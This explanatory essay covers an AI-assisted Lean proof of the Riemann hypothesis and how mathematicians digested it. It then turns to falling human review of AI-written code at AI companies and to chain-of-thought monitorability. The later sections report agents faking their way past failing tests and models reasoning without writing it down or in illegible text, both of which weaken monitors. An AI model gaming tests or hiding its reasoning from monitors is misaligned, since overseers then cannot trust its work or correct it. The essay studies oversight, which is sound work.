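The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis on 21 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had by then recompiled the code without finding an error. Buzzard's question of whether the formal statement is correct was much easier to answer here than for Yang–Mills. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

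On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second claimed proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, according to Torres. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to identify problems. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's draft was readable but, unlike Alpöge's unreadable code, did not prove the hypothesis.

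Some mathematicians still objected to how Alpöge released his result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Their complaint is reasonable, because Alpöge left the explaining to others. But waiting also has a drawback, since nobody outside the committee could work on the Yang–Mills text while the physicists kept it private.

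### The 250,000 pages

Many early reports said that a written version of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this figure had been a joke, and apologised. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as explaining that he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to such a problem and did not think he could produce anything readable, so he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible.

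The length of the code is also a poor measure of the argument's difficulty. Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately started removing the unnecessary parts of the code. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, followed their progress and reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) that they cut the code by about a fifth. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter editions produced with Claude.

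| Version | Date | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 20 November | about 17.4 million |
| Original after the volunteers' cuts | 26 November | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000, or 478,000 by Dehaye's count |
| Compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 |

The two figures for the readable edition probably differ because the sources counted different things. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) excludes comments and blank lines from its figure for the compact edition, and a readable edition would have many of both. Dehaye took his number from the project's files.

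Both editions prove the same main theorems as the original. Lean makes this sort of editing unusually safe, because an editor can delete a thousand lines without understanding them and use the checker to find out whether the proof needed them. A shorter proof is therefore not evidence that anyone understands it better. At five seconds a line, a person could read the compact edition in under three weeks, but following the argument would take much longer.

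The shortening also slowed quickly. By the morning of 27 November, people and agents had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but it still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye concluded that the next large reduction would need a new mathematical step rather than more small edits, though two days is a short time on which to base that judgement.

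### How the proof works

Alpöge says his proof descends from one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. This counterpart is about arithmetic on a clock with *q* hours, where *q* is prime. On such a clock, an equation like *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has about *q* solutions, and the counterpart implies that the number of solutions differs from *q* by at most 2√*q*. If *q* is 10,007, for example, the difference is at most about 200.

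Stepanov's method uses polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ − 4*x* + 3. The highest power in a polynomial is its degree, and a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. A zero can count more than once, as in (*x* − 1)¹⁰, where the zero at *x* = 1 counts ten times. If every zero of a degree-100 polynomial counts ten times, it has at most ten different zeros. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of limited degree with a repeated zero at every solution he wanted to count, which limited the number of solutions.

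The number of repetitions, *m*, can't be too small or too large. Leaving out constants, Stepanov's limit exceeds the expected number of solutions by about *q*/*m* + *m*. When *q* is about 10,000, this excess is 1,010 if *m* is 10 or 1,000, but only 200 if *m* is 100. The best choice of *m* is √*q*, which explains why the error in the final result is also about √*q*.

Stepanov created the repeated zeros with a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The nearest equivalent for whole numbers is repeated divisibility. If 2 divides a number ten times, the number is a multiple of 1,024, so it is either zero or at least 1,024 in size. A limit on the size of a nonzero number also limits how many different primes can divide it. No positive whole number below a million has more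 than seven different prime factors, because the product of the first eight primes is 9,699,690.

The new proof uses a similar conflict. According to the Czech site Root.cz, one of its central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Alpöge and Claude replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude proposed that counting the primes up to *X* should take about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

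Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's balance makes the square root look natural in hindsight, but it is much harder to see how anyone can build such a long chain and still control the size of the result.

### Who could explain what by early December

At least ten written accounts of the proof appeared within 24 hours, but Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, estimates in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that they covered only 15 to 20 per cent of it. They described the basic strategy but not the construction of the chain, which he calls the "theta tower" and which seems to contain the most valuable ideas.

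His team used several dozen AI agents to work through that construction over four days, sending hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost in the disorderly code. The mathematicians also found that some key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names did not appear in the code. Readers can now learn those steps from papers written for people.

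Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the core argument in 15 steps. They connect the primes with theta functions and elliptic curves, which are curves given by equations like the one in Stepanov's counterpart. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote his longer, 265-page account under his direction. It was still incomplete in late November because several intermediate results lacked readable proofs. He later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page version with Claude and marked exactly which steps readers must take on trust.

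Two other accounts are attempts to reconstruct the proof in detail. The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki published 1,155, along with an interactive map that links the argument to the code. AI wrote much of both, and at the end of November nobody had completed an independent human review of either.

No one had read all of the original code. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understood the proof. Slijepčević was more optimistic, saying that mathematicians already understood the key elements well and that a professional could now read and check the whole argument, though it would probably take several years. Both can be right, since specialists may understand the important parts separately before anyone understands how they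 fit together.

### The same length for a proof people already understood

The proof's length of 17 million lines doesn't imply that its ideas are beyond people. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while Wiles's own paper has 129 pages. Yet the formal proof's argument follows a simplified version of Wiles's proof that number theorists have studied for decades.

Anthropic says the code is so much longer because a written proof skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, while a Lean proof must include every step, and only a small part of that earlier work was available in Lean. Dozens of agents had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems over 11 days. Early on, they also lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, and their failed attempts still make up about 7 per cent of the finished proof, not counting routine code.

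Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project has 7,654 pages, so that is about 2,000 lines a page, compared with 100,000 for each page of Wiles's paper. Code of roughly the same length can therefore correspond to one long paper or to a reference work of several thousand pages, and people had already understood both.

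### How many fields the proof draws on

A proof's breadth across mathematics might be a better sign of its difficulty than its length. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five Lean proofs, two of which people found with AI. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of its results.

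Zador measures the effective number of fields in a proof. A proof scores 1 if all its steps belong to one field and 12 if they are spread evenly over twelve fields. If most of the steps are in one field and only a few are in the other eleven, the score is much lower. He also measures the share of links that cross between fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with a score of 12 for fields and 29 per cent of its links crossing between them.

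These results are suggestive at best. Zador notes that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the whole map automatically. He also had to use a rougher method for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the other three proofs, so the ranking is less secure. File names can describe their contents poorly, and unnecessary detours in the code could make a proof seem broader than its argument requires.

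If the scores are roughly right, they help explain why people find the proof hard. A specialist in any one of the twelve fields would be a beginner in most of the others. Dividing the work among specialists would only partly solve the problem, because so many steps depend on results from another field. Each idea in a broad proof may still be familiar, and as far as Zador knows, this one needed no new kind of mathematics.

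Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that proving the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So far, the proof looks more like a new connection. People can usually learn a new connection once someone has pointed it out, although this one may require them to learn a great deal about both areas.

### Tao's case for digesting proofs

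On the day Alpöge posted his note, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force acting on it. A similar result for Navier–Stokes came second, with a written argument that was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean. This ranking did not measure certainty, since by the next day the Riemann proof was the one that independent checkers had certified.

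Tao had already argued, in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, for paying more attention to digestion. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. He most values what he calls canonicalisation, in which a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, and he expects AI to make proofs abundant.

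In an essay that McBurnett also quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare the effect on mathematicians' credit to what happens when strangers who can make gold arrive in a city that uses it as money. The gold is still beautiful, but nobody can pay with it anymore.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and people began explaining its proof within a day without any new reward. Few of the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are likely to get the same attention, though their readers will need explanations just as much. The quick response to the Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence that no change is needed.

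Competition to be first can also affect how people explain a proof. Dehaye had been developing his own, shorter reading of the proof when Anthropic's edition appeared. His first reaction was to publish everything he had at once, to show that he had already been working on these ideas.

A first proof is still useful to people looking for the right one. Slijepčević says mathematicians have several elegant but incomplete arguments for the Riemann hypothesis, each missing one or two pieces. He hopes some idea buried in the new proof will supply one of the missing pieces.

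### Volume, depth and explanations by machines

Most of the difficulty so far has come from the length of the code. Much of the original was unnecessary, and the compact edition is about 230 times shorter. Readers also could not tell from the code why Claude had chosen its methods, and Alpöge could explain only part of this. Both problems eased within two weeks. If Slijepčević is right that one mathematician could check everything in several years, a human can follow the ideas, at least step by step.

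That is not the same as seeing why the theorem is true. The theta tower may have a simple explanation that nobody has found yet, or people may only ever be able to follow it one step at a time. Two weeks of work is not enough to tell which. Alpöge expects massive simplification and thinks this kind of difficulty is a sign that mathematicians lack the right concepts.

AI systems wrote most of the explanations. Lean can check a shorter version of the code, but it cannot check whether 1,687 pages of prose describe that code correctly. Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch between the written argument and the code in the Navier–Stokes work. The Riemann proof at first avoided this problem because it had no written argument, but now it has several. An error in one of them would not cast doubt on the theorem, but readers could learn a false reason for it.

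An explanation can also be accurate but not very helpful. Tao calls AI's record on mathematical exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. An explanation of this kind of proof could contain fifty pages of routine estimates and only one paragraph on the theta tower. Adriazola's list of steps taken on trust is a useful safeguard because readers can see from it where their understanding stops.

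People can still learn from a machine's explanation. Students learn from textbooks without having discovered anything in them, and a mathematician who learns the proof from Claude understands it as well as one who learns it from a colleague. But it is hard to know whether anyone has learned it. One possible sign is that people can use the method elsewhere. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions. Axiom builds AI systems that do mathematics, though, so its result may show only that machines can reuse the method. Its formal proof also assumes three published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

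Mathematicians working without the machine's help could provide better evidence, for example by explaining what goes wrong if the chain of theta lifts is too short, or by using the idea to complete one of the elegant partial proofs. Slijepčević believes there is a proof that a mathematician could grasp intuitively and check in much less time, and his team is now looking for one.

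## AI-written code inside AI companies: more than people can read

Dozens of people spent two weeks explaining the Riemann proof, a single piece of code with a precise statement of what it proves. AI companies add machine-written code to their systems every day, mostly without such a statement, and nobody could study all of it that closely. Some of it trains and tests the next models, so an unnoticed mistake can affect a model that millions of people use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such a flaw is costly to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and that it may never be found. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand.

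### How much of the code and research AI does

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent, Claude Code. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures for two other companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in a 2026 interview that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI writes 75 per cent of Google's new code and that engineers approve it.

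The companies may not be counting the same things. Anthropic's figure covers lines merged for production use, while its leaders' estimate of 90 per cent or more also includes scripts and experiments. The percentages also don't show how much code there is to read. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing colleagues' code took an hour a day in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day.

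Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that AI lets people produce large amounts of code of very little value with little effort. Reviewers could reasonably skim such code if they could first identify it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, contains the best-known figure for research. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind this figure, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request while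 a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At level 3, it "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition of "leads" does not require the supervisor to understand the work. Someone who reads every line and someone who only glances at the test results could both count as supervising. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

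People see little of the agents' activity, judging by figures in the same report. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent takes it. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so about one record in every one to two million reaches a person this way.

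That may be a good use of their time if the monitors choose the right 50. But people who read only those 50 cannot tell what the monitors missed, so they would also need to read some records chosen at random.

Outsiders have less evidence to work with. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence the group found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

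### What staff still read

Some people who build these models say they no longer read much code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first had produced. According to roon, people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

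These individual remarks don't show how common the experience is, but they fit what Anthropic says about itself. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In July Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only when something needs their attention.

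Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they did any harm. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is useful. But the test is weak evidence about whether people or Claude make better reviewers, because it left out every bug that people had already caught.

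Engineers can usually understand any one piece of Claude's code, so the difficulty is mostly that there is too much of it to read. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Sometimes a long piece of machine work ends in a result that is very easy to understand. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. The engineer could confirm the cause by switching the setting on and off.

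### Measuring review in public projects

AI companies do not publish figures on how carefully people review their code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared January to March 2024, before programming agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Merged changes per quarter rose from about 54,000 to 162,000 between the first and last periods.

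Many AI tools leave a mark on the code they write, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. The researchers found such marks in 17 per cent of the changes submitted in the last quarter. The true share is probably higher, because some tools don't leave marks and some projects delete them.

| Measure | Early 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines submitted per regular contributor per quarter (median) | 6,260 | 17,720 |
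| Human comments per thousand lines, AI-assisted changes | 4.0 (all changes) | 1.4 |
| Human comments per thousand lines, other changes | 4.0 (all changes) | 1.8 |
| Share of other changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | near 80% |

The first row shows a rise of 183 per cent among 337 people who contributed steadily in every quarter. Comments fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent on changes made without AI. The share of changes made without AI that received a formal review stayed almost the same, so a manager who looked only at that share would have seen no problem.

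Reviewers may have about as much attention to give as before and be spreading it over nearly three times as much code. Suppose a contributor's code drew ten comments a quarter in early 2024. The contributor now submits 2.83 times as much code, and each line draws 36 to 46 per cent as many comments, so the code would now draw 10 to 13 comments a quarter. This is only a rough illustration, because the two sets of figures cover somewhat different groups of changes.

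Still, comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, so better code would lower the rate even if people read it as carefully as before. Reviewers can also discuss a change in a meeting, or leave small errors to an AI reviewer. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which nobody ever read closely. A comment doesn't prove understanding either, since someone can correct a spelling mistake without knowing what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a falling comment rate nor a steady one proves how well people understand the code.

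It is also hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI, because comments became much rarer even on changes with no trace of AI. Some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers could not detect, and the reviewers may have been busy with AI-written code elsewhere.

Human review declined most for 42 very active accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, usually too many for a person to have written by hand. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by mid-2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share reviewed fell less, to about 40 per cent. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent.

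The private code of AI companies differs from public projects because the companies have paid staff, their own review tools and far more agents. The GitHub figures therefore show that volume can reduce human review, but not how much it has done so at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Bainbridge's irony

People might cope with some of the volume by reading only the code that matters most. They would need to be good at spotting problems in it, and relying on AI may weaken that skill.

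The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Most days the operator has little to do, and so gets little practice. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in an unusual situation that requires more skill than normal operation does.

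Watching is hard, and Bainbridge cited Mackworth's clock-watching experiments as evidence. She also noted that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, so a person cannot check those decisions one by one as they happen, however hard they try. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also worried about where future operators would come from. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. Most senior software engineers today likewise learned to program before agents existed.

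In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents. Agents often ask permission before acting, and users who see such requests all day develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, since developers commonly train models on human feedback and careless approvals could teach a model that poor work is acceptable.

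Staff at AI companies have had similar worries. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how AI was changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). They expressed both hope and concern. One concern was that supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

### An experiment on learning with AI

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete a short task with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

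The developers who had used AI learned less on average, scoring 50 per cent compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs to find an agent's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how the developers used the assistant. Those who mainly asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 per cent or more, while those who left most of the work to it averaged less than 40 per cent. But the groups were small and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may just have been more curious or more able.

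The experiment studied people who never acquired a skill, not experts who lost one. They used an assistant that answered questions, rather than an agent that works alone for hours, and were tested the same day. Someone who leaves everything to an agent might learn even less, but this experiment doesn't show that.

Professional Go players improved after they began training with superhuman programs, so reliance on machines does not always make people worse. But the players still chose their own moves in tournaments, and the programs quickly showed them their mistakes. An engineer who approves an agent's code gets much less practice, and may not hear about a mistake for months. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Engineers could do something similar by writing some code themselves, or by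 looking for bugs that a colleague has planted.

### How developers check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what supervision involves. It draws on interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

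Developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must not delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and many found this harder than reviewing their own code. One developer who wanted to make a tiny change, such as to a font size, spent a long time working out how the code fitted together. If a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

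To save time, developers assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. Some simply trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Others were stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Several were careful with large existing systems but let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would rely on. This is sensible as long as the prototype doesn't later become part of a real product.

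Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues also chose experienced users, whose tasks were fairly small. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. A developer who skims the output of a ten-minute task has more reason to skim the output of a two-day task, and could miss more by doing so.

### Tests, libraries and compilers

A good reply to all this is that engineers have never read most of the code they depend on. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and hardly anyone reads those instructions. Programmers use libraries of other people's code without opening most of the files, and run tests to check that everything still works. Perhaps AI agents are the next step, with English in place of a programming language. One developer in the interviews thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests,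 they could treat the code as a black box and let AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed.

This works well when the result is easy to measure. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People can count the remaining errors without reading the fixes, but they would have to read some of them to know whether a fix had removed the cause of an error or only stopped the system from reporting it.

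The comparison with compilers is weaker. A programmer who ignores the compiler's output has written or read the source program, and the rules of the language determine what that program does. A request in English leaves many decisions open. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code for exactly that journey, while an experienced programmer would also let the user set the length of the stop. Another developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part of the project. A popular compiler also has so many users that someone is likely to find and report its bugs, whereas an agent's mistake may exist in only one company's code.

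Libraries also differ from agents' code in that the person who wrote a library usually knows why it works, so the profession understands it even if most of its users do not. If an agent writes a program and nobody reads it, nobody may know why it works. Engineers can ask the agent to explain the program, but one of the interviewed developers estimated that the reasons it gave were wrong about a tenth of the time, and it sounded just as confident when they were.

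Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose the tests for a calendar program check that 2024 and 2028 are leap years and that 2025 is not. Code that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes, but will be wrong in 2100. A reader who knows the full rule could see the mistake at once. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it may misunderstand the request in the same way in both. Bodkin and colleagues also cite research in which agents left work incomplete or faked their way past failing tests, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code works when the agent was aiming for a pass.

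Tests are least adequate for the code that trains AI models, because nobody can list in advance everything a model should do. If a faulty program left out a tenth of the examples meant to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, the training would still finish. The model might also pass the usual tests, if none of them covered the missing examples. An engineer who understood how the program selected its examples could find the fault by reading a few lines. Bodkin and colleagues want "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors check that such a person exists.

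## The reasoning of language models: whether people can still follow it

An engineer with no time to read all the code an agent writes could read the agent's reasoning instead. Most leading language models write a chain of thought before they answer, often in ordinary English. The chain of thought might reveal that the agent misread the request, even when the finished code looks fine. But it helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

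### Why written reasoning is informative

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and each layer builds on the results of earlier ones. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 steps, each depending on the last, before it writes a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read it back and start again from the first layer.

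AI systems can reason in writing, much as people do arithmetic on paper. Most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 × 6,291, and anyone who looks at the paper can see where they went wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the written reasoning of AI systems a "unique opportunity for AI safety" but warned that it might be fragile.

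Developers usually leave most of the reading of a model's reasoning to another model, called a monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But a monitor may predict accurately from text that no person can follow, so a good score does not prove that people understand the reasoning.

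Outsiders often cannot see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A company could close this opacity gap by changing a setting.

Even a reader with full access may not learn how the model reached its answer. The model may reason without writing it down, write in a form that people cannot read, or write something readable that omits what drove the answer. These problems can be hard to tell apart, since a missing step and a disguised step both leave the reader without the real one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and recommends looking for the earliest one that fails.

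### Reasoning that is never written down

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published findings on 2 December 2026 about how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best model tested earlier had reached about six minutes.

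Both times are rough estimates of difficulty and apply only to mathematics. They measure what a model can do without writing out its working, not how often it leaves the working out in normal use. Still, a reader can count on seeing the working only when the model can't solve the problem without it. A problem that would take a good student half an hour may no longer be hard enough to require Astra to write out its working.

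In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI might change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models could reason without writing, and how well they could change their written reasoning when told to. They found that models with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text) reason better without writing. Lowering perplexity is the goal of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

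Better prediction might go together with more unwritten reasoning, because ordinary text contains many gaps that a model has to work out before it writes anything. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, it has to work out 408. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores as the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that solved long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

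The problem is hard to avoid because the same improvement makes models more capable in general. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the link and called on all the leading companies to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done.

A model's design also affects whether people can follow its reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth". A model with this design, also called a looped model, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If it has 100 layers and runs them eight times, it can do up to 800 steps in a row without writing anything.

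Readers may not notice a change in monitorability from the length of the text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two looped models from the Ouro family at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. For most tasks, the written reasoning stayed about the same length. Changes in monitorability between four and eight loops did not correlate significantly with changes in length.

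Companies also have a financial reason to shorten their models' reasoning, because every token takes computing time. The Russian business magazine Инк describes OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests a day would have to pay more for readable reasoning.

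### Reasoning that people cannot read

After pretraining, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to success. They often grade only the final answer. Training then doesn't reward the model for keeping its reasoning readable, so it may stop reasoning in full sentences.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages and was hard to read. For its next model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

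Arun Jose tested 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Apart from the Claude models, they often wrote illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer, and the reasoning became less legible on harder questions. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent when Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed. Some of the illegible text may therefore be a useless leftover from training.

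Some examples may also come from faulty set-ups. With the wrong settings, R1 can produce strings of unrelated words in both its reasoning and its answers. OpenAI's o3 model is different. In examples published in 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, o3 repeatedly uses words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" in odd places, as if they had acquired a special meaning.

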